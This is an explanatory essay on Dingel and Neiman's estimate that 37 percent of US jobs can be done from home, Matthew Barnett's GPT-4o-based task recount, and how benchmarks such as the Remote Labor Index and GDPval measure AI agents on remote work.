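# Dingel and Neiman's Remote-Work Estimate as a Gauge of the Work AI Could Automate

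## How Dingel and Neiman counted the jobs that can be done at home

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, economists at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, estimated that 37 percent of jobs in the United States can be done entirely from home. They published the estimate in April 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdowns, when nobody knew how much of the economy could keep running while people stayed at home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), they sorted every occupation in the country by whether people can do it wholly from home, then counted the workers in each group.

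Software that can operate a computer has advanced faster than robots have, so people who estimate the economic effects of AI wanted to know how much work needs only a computer. They later turned to Dingel and Neiman's estimate of 37 percent. Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, started from that figure and then made a new count of remote work, task by task.

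For both purposes, a remote-doable job is one that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The label doesn't specify whether a person or an AI does the work.

### The surveys and the rule

Dingel and Neiman used data from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes almost 1,000 occupations, such as travel agent, and the tasks within them, such as preparing an invoice. Some of its content comes from questionnaires in which workers describe their own jobs. Dingel and Neiman worked with whole occupations rather than individual tasks.

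O*NET has no question about whether a job can be done from home, so Dingel and Neiman had to infer it from the answers to two of its questionnaires. The Work Context questionnaire covers the physical and social setting of a job, such as how often people work outdoors, how often they send email, and what they wear. The Generalized Work Activities questionnaire covers how important broad activities are to the job, such as handling objects or operating vehicles. For a typical occupation, about 25 workers had answered each question.

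From these answers Dingel and Neiman built fifteen conditions, any of which disqualifies an occupation. Six of them give the flavour:

- The average respondent uses email less than once a month.
- The average respondent spends most of the time wearing protective or safety equipment.
- The average respondent spends most of the time walking or running.
- A majority of respondents work outdoors every day.
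- The average respondent faces exposure to disease or infection at least once a week.
- Performing for or working directly with the public is very important to the job.

Most of the other nine conditions concern machinery, vehicles and physical effort. An occupation scores zero if it meets any of the fifteen conditions and one if it meets none. For example, an occupation whose workers sit at a screen all day still scores zero if working directly with the public is very important to the job. The rule has no middle score for a job that people could do at home four days in five.

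In the last step, Dingel and Neiman merged their zeros and ones with 2018 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the number of workers in each occupation and their wages. To get the share of jobs that can be done at home, they added up the workers in the occupations that scored one and divided by the total number of workers. They calculated the share of wages the same way, using workers' pay.

All fifteen conditions describe obstacles to working at home. Dingel and Neiman did not consider how hard the work is or how much training or judgement it requires. Mathematicians and mail clerks both score one, while nearly all healthcare practitioners score zero. This was the right design for a lockdown, because a job's difficulty doesn't affect whether it can be done at home. But it means that the 37 percent figure can't be used to judge how demanding the remote-capable jobs are.

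### The results

The occupations that can be done at home accounted for 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of US wages, assuming people in all occupations work the same number of hours. The wage share is higher because these jobs tend to pay more. Dingel and Neiman cautioned against reading either number as a share of output, partly because jobs done at home and on site depend on one another.

The share of jobs that can be done at home ranges from about zero to 100 percent across occupation groups. It is 100 percent for computer and mathematical jobs, 97 percent for legal jobs and 88 percent for business and financial operations. Office and administrative support, a very large group, is at 65 percent, and sales is at 28 percent. The share is 5 percent for healthcare practitioners and rounds to zero for construction, food preparation and building cleaning.

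Each industry includes many occupations, so industry scores are less extreme than occupation scores. In finance and insurance, 76 percent of jobs can be done at home, compared with 22 percent in manufacturing and 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. Among large metropolitan areas, the share ranges from 51 percent in San Jose to 28 percent around Fort Myers, Florida. It tends to be higher where more residents hold a degree, with a correlation of 0.71.

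Dingel and Neiman also applied their classification to 85 other countries by matching the American occupations to an international list and weighting them by each country's employment. The share of jobs that can be done at home is lower in poorer countries. They estimate it at less than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey and more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. In countries where income per person is below a third of the American level, the share may be only half that of the United States.

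Dingel and Neiman's estimates for other countries assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, as they acknowledged. They could compare some of their results with those of Fernando Saltiel, who had used surveys of workers in ten developing economies. The two sets of estimates differ by only a few percentage points for Bolivia, Georgia and Macedonia. For Ghana, however, Dingel and Neiman estimate that 14 percent of jobs can be done at home, while Saltiel estimates about 5 percent. For Laos, the figures are 21 percent and about 9 percent. Differences in the years and regions covered may explain part of these gaps, but the American job descriptions probably overstate how many jobs can be done at home in the poorest countries.

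### In what sense 37 percent is an upper bound

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound on how many jobs might feasibly be done at home. They excluded jobs with features that clearly rule out working from home, but ignored the many features that only make it difficult. A job that a person could do at home only slowly, badly or at great inconvenience therefore counts in full.

They also compare their estimate with how much people worked at home before the pandemic. In 2018 fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, and those who did typically spent well under half of their working hours there. The estimate is also compatible with a much lower figure they quote from a review of alternative working arrangements by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which the median worker said that only 6 percent of the job was feasible from home. If 37 percent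 of workers can do everything at home, the median worker is among the other 63 percent and would be expected to give a low answer.

Dingel and Neiman intended the 37 percent figure as an upper bound, but the true share could be higher because their rule also excludes some jobs that people plainly can do from home. Travel agents, tax preparers and fundraisers, for example, all score zero, which lowers the total.

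### How far the number moves

The United States has 8.8 million teachers, and the rule counts nearly all of them (98 percent) as people who could do their jobs at home. That seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. If all teachers are instead counted as unable to work from home, on the view that teaching belongs in a classroom, the share of jobs that can be done at home falls by about six points, to 31 percent.

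Some of the fifteen conditions matter much more than others. In their June 2020 revision, Dingel and Neiman reported how many jobs meet each condition and how many fail on that condition alone. The second number is how many more jobs would count as doable at home if that condition were removed.

| Condition | Jobs that meet it (%) | Jobs that fail on it alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protective or safety equipment most of the time | 39 | 2.7 |
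| Walking or running most of the time | 29 | 0.1 |
| Working directly with the public very important | 22 | 8.6 |
| Email less than once a month | 17 | 0.6 |
| Operating vehicles or equipment very important | 6 | 1.0 |
| Outdoors every day | 4 | 0.0 |

Walking or running disqualifies 29 percent of jobs, but removing that condition would barely change the estimate, because nearly all of those jobs also fail another condition. By contrast, working with the public is the only obstacle for 8.6 percent of jobs. Without that condition, the share of jobs that can be done at home would rise from 37 to nearly 46 percent, and their share of wages from 46 to about 52 percent. It is also the most debatable of the fifteen conditions, since much work with the public happens by telephone or on a screen.

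Of all American jobs, 63 percent fail at least one of the conditions for work that can be done at home. Only 14 percent fail exactly one, so about half fail two or more and would still fail if Dingel and Neiman dropped any single condition.

Changing all the cut-offs together has a larger effect. Wiebe (2025), in *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, a reanalysis for the Institute for Replication, pointed out that Dingel and Neiman did not justify their choice of cut-offs. The survey answers run on a scale from 1 to 5, where "very important" is a 4. Wiebe moved every cut-off by half a point in each direction. The share of jobs that count as doable from home was 59 percent with the more lenient cut-offs and 25 percent with the stricter ones.

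That is a wide range for a small change in the cutoffs. A typical average rests on only about 25 answers, so sampling noise alone could move an occupation part of the way across a half-point gap. But Wiebe's two versions shift all fifteen cutoffs in the same direction at once, which is a harsher test than asking whether any one of them is misplaced. The results of 25 and 59 percent are better read as the limits of what the method can produce than as rival estimates.

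Dingel and Neiman also checked their estimate without using thresholds. Each of them separately scored every occupation 0, 0.5 or 1 by judgement, and they averaged the two scores. They agreed in about 85 percent of cases. In the April 2020 version of the paper, they reported that by this method 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, could be done at home.

When Dingel and Neiman judged each job themselves, their total came within five points of the survey rule's. The totals are close partly by luck, because the two methods disagree in both directions and the differences partly cancel out. Judging by hand raised the share of architecture and engineering jobs that can be done at home from 61 to 88 percent, and cut the share of personal care and service jobs from 26 percent to zero. The match gives some support to the national total, but the score for a single occupation is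 much less dependable.

### Checks against what people did

The lockdowns soon made it possible to test the estimate. In *Work from Home After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020) asked people how often they had commuted in February and in May 2020, using an online survey they modelled on the government's main labour-force survey. Of those at work in May, 35.2 percent worked entirely from home, up from 8.2 percent in February.

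The 35 percent figure supports Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent less strongly than it appears to, because their share refers to all the jobs that existed in 2018, and many of those jobs had gone by May 2020. In the same survey, employment fell from 73.2 to 54.0 percent of adults under 65. Only about 24 percent of the people who had been working in February were working wholly from home in May. In a direct comparison, Bick and colleagues found that 71.7 percent of the workers who could work from home by Dingel and Neiman's count did so.

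The missing 28 percent do not show that the count was too high, because some jobs that could be done at home disappeared for a while when customers stopped buying. People who had worked from home every day before the pandemic lost their jobs at nearly the same rate as daily commuters, 26.5 percent against 27.7 percent.

Other surveys from those weeks gave higher figures. In one, about half of workers said they were working from home; in another, 62 percent of labour services came from home. Bick and colleagues suspected that those online samples contained too many home workers. If so, actual home-working stayed below Dingel and Neiman's ceiling.

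The pattern across industries and countries is stronger evidence than the match in the totals. Dingel and Neiman noted from the same survey that industries with a high share of jobs that can be done at home were the ones where many people worked from home in May 2020. For Europe, they used a poll of more than 85,000 people by Eurofound, an EU agency, and compared their estimate for each of 26 countries with the share of employees who said they had started working from home because of Covid-19. The two were very closely correlated. This is good evidence for the ranking of countries but weaker evidence for the level of the estimates, since people who began doing only part of their work at home also answered yes.

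### Jobs that people do at home now

Most people returned to the workplace after the pandemic emergency ended. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, report that about 26 percent of paid workdays in July 2026 were worked from home, based on a monthly survey of American workers aged 20 to 64. Over the year to August 2026, 12 percent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 percent split their week between home and workplace, and 62 percent were on site every day.

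The 12 percent is the closest current counterpart to Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, because both refer to doing the whole job from home. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), 35 percent of workers did at least part of their job from home on a typical working day in 2025. That figure is closer to 37 percent but less comparable, because it includes people who only answered email for an hour before leaving for the office.

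Feasibility explains only part of the gap between 12 and 37 percent. Barrero and colleagues also found that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees want. Many people who could work entirely from home are therefore in the office because their employer prefers it.

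## How Matthew Barnett recounted remote work by task

When Matthew Barnett wrote his article for Epoch AI, AI systems had become good at language and images, but a robot that could fully clean an ordinary suburban house still looked years away. He therefore asked what would happen to the economy if AI automated only remote work, meaning work that people can do entirely from home on a computer.

Dingel and Neiman had counted whole jobs, but Barnett wanted to count tasks because automation rarely makes an entire occupation obsolete at once. Machines usually take over one activity at a time. Software might prepare a firm's invoices for years before it can settle a dispute with a customer. A count of jobs misses this gradual change because it includes each occupation entirely or not at all.

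### Labelling the tasks

O*NET describes each task in a short sentence. Barnett used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label each task, based on its description, as one that a person can do remotely or one that has to be done in person. He then checked a small random sample himself, and the labels seemed accurate to him. His article doesn't give an error rate for this check.

GPT-4o labelled 34 percent of the tasks as remote. Barnett also used the labels to assess whole occupations by their most important tasks. The five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13 percent of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18 percent.

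The results surprised Barnett because only 13 percent of occupations passed a test that covers just five tasks, far fewer than one would expect if 37 percent of jobs can be done entirely from home. A test that covered every task would be harder to pass, so by GPT-4o's labels at most 13 percent of occupations are fully remote.

### Why the two counts disagree

Barnett attributed the gap to the studies' different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home during a pandemic. He wanted to predict which tasks might soon be automated by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, in this case by operating a computer. He suggested that the pandemic had temporarily changed people's standards for an adequate remote service, which makes the classifications hard to compare.

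That account fits teachers well, since Dingel and Neiman's rule counted nearly all of them as able to work from home. But reclassifying every teacher lowers the total only to 31 percent, still far above 18 percent.

The idea that the pandemic made Dingel and Neiman's standard more lenient fits doctors badly. Barnett himself gives telehealth as an example of a service that moved online in the pandemic, possibly with some loss of quality, yet Dingel and Neiman scored nearly all healthcare practitioners as unable to work from home. Their survey rule didn't measure quality, so the pandemic couldn't have relaxed its quality standard. The rule was lenient because its design let through jobs that people could do only badly at home.

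The difference in method probably explains more of the gap. An occupation may be mostly desk work but have building inspection as one of its five main tasks. It passes Dingel and Neiman's rule if it meets none of the disqualifying conditions, but the inspections alone make it fail Barnett's top-five test. Such mixed jobs tend to count as remote in Dingel and Neiman's study and as non-remote in Barnett's.

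Labelling mistakes widen the gap further, because the 13 percent is much more sensitive to them than the 34 percent. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly rejected one remote task in ten, at random. If the true share of remote tasks were 34 percent, the measured share would be about 31 percent. But an occupation with five tasks, all remote, would have only a 59 percent chance of getting every label right, so about four in ten such occupations would wrongly fail. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was wrong that often.

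Barnett gives his 13 and 18 percent as shares of occupations, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent is a share of workers, although Barnett describes it as a share of occupations. Weighting Barnett's percentages by employment could raise or lower them considerably.

The decline in remote work since 2020 gives Barnett some support. *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey from October 2020. Among workers who had stayed employed throughout the pandemic, 31.6 percent always worked from home, and another 21.9 percent did so sometimes or rarely. Today only 12 percent of full-time employees are fully remote. We would expect a drop of that size if many of the 2020 arrangements were stopgaps. But employers' preferences account for some of the drop, and it means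 little that 12 percent of employees is close to 13 percent of occupations.

### The same share of tasks in two different economies

The same share of remote tasks can be spread across jobs in different ways, and the difference matters a great deal to workers. Two hypothetical economies each have 100 workers who do ten tasks apiece. In both, 340 of the 1,000 tasks, or 34 percent, are remote.

In the divided economy, 34 people do only remote tasks and the other 66 do none. In the mixed economy, everyone does both kinds, with 40 people having four remote tasks each and the other 60 having three.

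Suppose AI learns to do every remote task well enough for employers to accept. In the divided economy, employers can replace 34 workers outright, and the other 66 jobs stay the same. In the mixed economy, they can't replace anyone outright, because every worker still has at least six tasks that must be done in person. A count of fully remote jobs would give 34 percent for the divided economy and zero for the mixed one.

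Zero would still be a poor forecast of job losses. If all tasks take equally long, the 660 tasks left over in the mixed economy add up to only 66 full-time jobs. An employer with a large staff in one occupation could combine the leftover tasks into fewer jobs and let people go. This wouldn't be possible with only one person in that occupation, and a nurse can't easily take on a plumber's leftover tasks.

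Employers might also keep everyone and get more done. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, warns that an occupation's average exposure to AI can hide whether a few tasks are affected or nearly all of them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends the time on strategy instead. The service improves and its price may fall, but a list of remote tasks isn't enough to predict whether demand for it will grow or clients will need fewer lawyers.

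The United States falls between the two imaginary economies. Its remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but far less completely than in the divided economy. If each task had a 34 percent chance of being remote, independent of the others, the first three tasks on the list would all be remote in fewer than 4 percent of occupations, and the first five in fewer than half a percent. Barnett found 18 percent for the first three and 13 percent for the first five.

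Medical scientist is a good example of a mixed job. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 of the job's tasks from O*NET in order of importance. Following safety procedures when handling toxic materials ranks first, and preparing tissue samples ranks near the top, above writing journal articles and grant applications. An AI that did all the writing would change the job considerably, but someone would still have to work in the laboratory.

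### Counting jobs, tasks or pay

The three main figures are 37 percent of jobs, 34 percent of tasks and 46 percent of wages. The figures for jobs and wages use Dingel and Neiman's classification, while the figure for tasks uses GPT-4o's and counts every task once. The 34 and 37 percent figures measure different things, so their closeness doesn't mean that they confirm each other. The whole-occupation results show how far the two classifications diverge.

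| Figure | What it measures | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Workers in jobs that people can do entirely from home | How many people could keep working in a lockdown? |
| 46% | Wages of those workers | How much do employers pay for such jobs? |
| 34% | Remote tasks, each counted once | How much of the range of work activities needs only a computer? |
| 13–18% | Occupations whose five or three most important tasks are all remote | How many occupations could AI largely take over as they stand? |

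Barnett used the 34 percent figure, which comes from a plain count of tasks, as the initial share of remote work in his calculation. A plain count isn't quite right for estimating an effect on GDP because it ignores pay, so booking a meeting room counts as much as negotiating a merger. It also ignores how long a task takes and how many people do it.

Weighting tasks by pay would probably raise the 34 percent figure. If the 37 percent of workers whose jobs can be done remotely earn 46 percent of wages, they earn about 45 percent more on average than other workers. If remote tasks carried the same premium over other tasks, they would account for about 43 percent of pay. This is only an illustration, because employers pay people for whole jobs, so nobody observes a wage for each task. A surgeon's paperwork can be done remotely, for example, but most of the surgeon's salary is presumably for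 operating, so spreading the salary evenly over the tasks would greatly overstate the value of the paperwork.

### Other uses at Epoch AI

The 34 percent figure is Barnett's own estimate, not an official Epoch AI one. His article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where each post gives its author's views, and other writers at the organisation have made different choices.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher there, went back to Dingel and Neiman's estimate. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) treats the full automation of remote work as the milestone to forecast and estimates the revenue AI would earn on reaching it. Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and 46 percent of wages go to jobs people can do from home, so he put the US figure at $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so simple scaling gives about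 $30 trillion worldwide, which he cut to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

Erdil then asked when AI revenue might reach $20 trillion, using the chip maker NVIDIA's sales as a guide. If those sales kept growing exponentially, they would reach that level in seven to eight years. He expected growth to slow, so his median forecast for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten.

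The choice between 46 and 34 percent makes little difference. Barnett's figure would lower the threshold by about a quarter, to roughly $15 trillion. With revenue doubling every year, AI companies would reach it only about five months sooner, though the gap would be larger if growth has slowed by then. A bigger weakness is the assumption that AI companies would earn about as much as the workers they replace. If they charged a tenth as much for the same work, they could automate all remote work and still earn far less than $20 trillion.

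Other Epoch AI work uses neither Dingel and Neiman's figures nor Barnett's. The article that lists the tasks of medical scientists takes an approach close to Barnett's. It uses GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. It doesn't estimate a share for the whole economy.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI feeds into economic growth, has no category for remote work. It ranks tasks only by complexity and assumes that AI can do 10 percent of them at the start. Its creators considered separating manual from cognitive tasks, but thought the result would be highly speculative without good measurements of what physical tasks are worth. Much the same lack of measurements makes it hard to attach pay to Barnett's tasks.

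Before Barnett's count, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had assumed values for the share of tasks that stay with humans. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they tried 5, 10 and 25 percent, and conceded that they had no good information about which values were plausible. They were considering AI that could replace people very widely, including in physical work. If AI could do only the remote tasks in Barnett's count, 66 percent of tasks would stay with humans.

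More recently, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that economists and forecasters have used O*NET to predict the consequences of remote-work automation, among other things. But they consider its tasks far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. The closest occupation to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which would describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

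They drew up a list of more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems. They split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and rated each one from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the work with little or no human involvement. Barnett could use broader descriptions because he only needed to know whether someone has to be physically present, and most software work doesn't require that, however finely it is divided. But a single yes or no hides partial automation, whether it is given for a broad task or for an occupation.

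## Whether work that can be done remotely is work that AI can automate

Barnett's count of remote tasks is also a count of automatable tasks only if an AI agent can do whatever a person can do through a computer. A task is automatable if a machine can do it in place of a person, to a standard the buyer accepts.

### The argument from the computer interface

A fully remote worker receives and delivers all work through a computer, as text, pictures, sound or files. An AI agent that can read a screen, listen, speak, type and click can therefore use every channel the worker uses, without hands, a vehicle or new equipment at the workplace. An AI doing plumbing would need a machine that could reach under the sink, however much it knew about pipes. Once one agent can do a remote job, its developer can run thousands of copies, whereas a robot maker has to build each additional machine.

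Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, have since argued that AI threatens remote work more than work that depends on meeting in person. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies working from home, has argued that fully remote jobs are especially vulnerable to AI.

An AI doesn't need a body to do a job that can be done remotely, but it may not be good enough at the work. In April 2020, people could do 37 percent of jobs entirely through a computer, while AI systems could do hardly any of those jobs from start to finish. AI has improved greatly since then, but the 37 percent figure doesn't measure what AI can do.

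### Remote work and exposure to AI

Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI affects. *Remote Work and AI*, a preliminary draft by Gallacher (2024), compares Dingel and Neiman's classification with an AI exposure score across 646 American occupations. Such scores estimate how far an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do. This one, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, links uses of AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, and most occupations score between −2 and 2. By Gallacher's estimates, the chance that an occupation can be done remotely rises from about one in four at a score of zero to nearly three in four at a score of 1.

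The remote-work and AI-exposure measures are correlated partly because of how they are built. Both draw on O*NET and give low scores to jobs that rely on strength and movement. The correlation mainly shows that remote jobs and AI-exposed jobs are both mostly desk jobs.

The exposure score also doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, so it doesn't measure automation alone. Gallacher therefore added a complementarity score, which estimates how far AI is likely to support workers in an occupation rather than replace them. On its own, this score has no clear relation to remote work. But among occupations with equal exposure, those that people can do from home score lower on complementarity. Gallacher contrasts customer service agents, whom AI might replace outright, with surgeons, whom it might help to plan an operation.

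This result supports treating remote work as automatable, but it is fragile. The link disappears when Gallacher groups the occupations into 22 broad categories. It is also absent across industries and across cities after accounting for exposure and income. Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues built the complementarity score partly from O*NET answers about physical proximity and outdoor work, so some of the link probably comes from measuring the same thing twice. The scores also did not predict early job losses. Between 2022 and 2023, more exposed occupations grew slightly faster than others, and remote work made no detectable difference.

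Growth in demand might keep Gans's lawyer in work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives other reasons why an occupation can keep its workers when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need a human to be accountable.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to track employment after generative AI came into wide use. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, employment fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, while it stayed stable for experienced workers. The result held when they left out occupations that people can do remotely. If AI caused the decline, it already affects employment outside remote work.

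### Jobs on the wrong side of the line

Dingel and Neiman's rule covers only where a job can be done. It leaves out how difficult the work is, who is responsible for mistakes, and how much the client has to trust the worker. Nearly all legal jobs count as work that can be done remotely, but a client who hires a lawyer may also want someone who can lose a licence for bad advice.

For some jobs, the classification looks wrong even about whether they can be done from home. Preschool teachers, childcare workers, couriers, photographers and ticket takers all count as fully able to work from home, but when Dingel and Neiman scored these occupations by their own judgement, they gave them all a zero. Software on a computer can't comfort a toddler or carry a parcel, yet anyone who reads the 37 percent as the share of automatable jobs counts these workers as replaceable by software.

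The estimate also errs in the other direction, giving low scores to some obvious candidates for automation. Telephone operators, reservation clerks, travel agents and tax preparers score zero, and credit counsellors and loan officers score 0.10 as a group. Dingel and Neiman rated all of them 1 when using their own judgement. The most likely cause of the low scores is the condition about working directly with the public, yet people already book flights and file simple tax returns with software.

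Some physical work can also be automated. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can do only 3 percent of transport and material-moving jobs and 1 percent of production jobs from home. But driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and robots have welded car bodies for decades. Felten and his co-authors based their exposure score on software uses such as image recognition and translation, not robots, so Gallacher's correlations couldn't have reflected this kind of automation.

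Some physical work may also become more like computer work. Once a car has cameras and electronic steering, driving it consists of reading sensor data and sending commands, much like operating a computer. The remaining obstacles are the machine's cost and reliability and the harm a mistake can do. A count of remote jobs excludes all such work, so it could underestimate what AI will eventually automate even if it greatly overestimates what agents can do today.

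### How agents do on paid freelance projects

The most direct way to find out what AI agents can do is to give them remote work and check the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each has a brief, the necessary files and the finished work a professional delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and computer games. Professionals spent an average of 29 hours on each, though half the projects took less than 12. The average cost was about $630.

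The agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The projects it succeeded on were mostly cheaper ones, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of the nearly $144,000 that all the projects were worth. Many of the failures across all agents were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36 percent, and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. One agent produced eight seconds of video for a project that required eight minutes.

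By July 2026 the best rate had risen to about 16 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1 percent, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6 percent.

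Part of the increase may come from better conditions for the agents. Brand and Burnham (2026) noted in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for Epoch AI, that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the testers extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the rise. Developers have released stronger models since July, so 15.8 percent probably understates what agents can do now.

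The index leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with the client, working in a team, or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists customer service and tutoring among the missing services. Back-end software development is also missing, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web page. Including all this work could raise or lower the rate. Agents are good at writing code and might do much better on back-end software than on animation, but a client who keeps changing the brief could make a project harder.

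The time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music. "Remote work" is a similarly loose category for predicting what agents can do, since remote tasks may have little in common except the use of a computer.

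Checking the work is also difficult. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. For now, an employer who replaces a remote worker with an agent still needs someone who can open the files and catch such failures.

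### Why scores on GDPval are higher

On another test of computer work, AI already does as well as professionals most of the time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *GDPval*. OpenAI built it from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. They chose mostly digital occupations with high total wages, using a method much like Barnett's for identifying remote tasks. GPT-4o labelled each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were. Unlike Barnett, they weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency.

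Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at that time was 4 percent.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
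| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts' versions of their own work |
| Typical output | Video, 3D models, designs, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Success | A client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's work | An expert prefers it to the professional's work or calls a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

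The type of output probably explains much of the gap, because AI models have been stronger at text than at visual work. One GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices. A project in the Remote Labor Index involves making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which requires using several unfamiliar programs and getting many small visual details right.

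Task length matters less than one might expect. Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take an expert about two hours. The best score was only 30 percent. Its creators deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, and the agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, whereas GDPval supplies only the relevant material. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context.

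More recent GDPval results are hard to compare with these. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on GDPval-AA v2, a third-party version of the test, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. This score ranks AI models against each other, so it doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests a whole job. In both, the agent receives one complete set of instructions and submits one set of results for grading, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is, ask colleagues and revise the work after feedback. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores would change jobs rather than eliminate them, with workers delegating more to AI and spending more time on planning and checking. GDPval's 74 percent therefore can't serve as an estimate of the share of remote work that employers could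 hand over to AI.

### Signs in the demand for workers

If agents could already replace many remote workers, demand for some of those workers should be falling. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to check for this, because clients can switch to AI one project at a time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work, though clients could still be buying fewer projects of other kinds.

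Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found lower growth in job postings at listed companies that were more exposed to AI agents. The paper measured exposure by how closely a company's share price moved with the weekly use of agents. For companies one standard deviation more exposed, growth in postings was 2.1 percent lower over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine. The reduction was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear relation to postings once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents.

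That distinction matters for Barnett's argument, which is about agents rather than AI in general. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and managers with the same expectations may stop hiring before any agent takes over the work. The measure also covers whole companies, so it can't separate their remote jobs from the rest.

### What a conditional question settles

Barnett can answer much of the evidence from these tests because he is estimating what would happen if AI could do all remote work, which doesn't require that it can do so today. A failed animation therefore doesn't count against his estimate. The Remote Labor Index is relevant to when AI might be able to do all remote work, and its rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year makes that ability easier to imagine.

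The same reply applies to the difficulty of the work. If we assume that agents can do every remote task, it doesn't matter that Dingel and Neiman never measured how hard the tasks are.

Errors in counting remote work change how much work the assumption covers. The mistake about childcare workers doesn't affect Barnett's 34 percent, because he used new labels for individual tasks. It does affect Erdil's forecast, because his revenue threshold uses the 46 percent of wages from the original classification.

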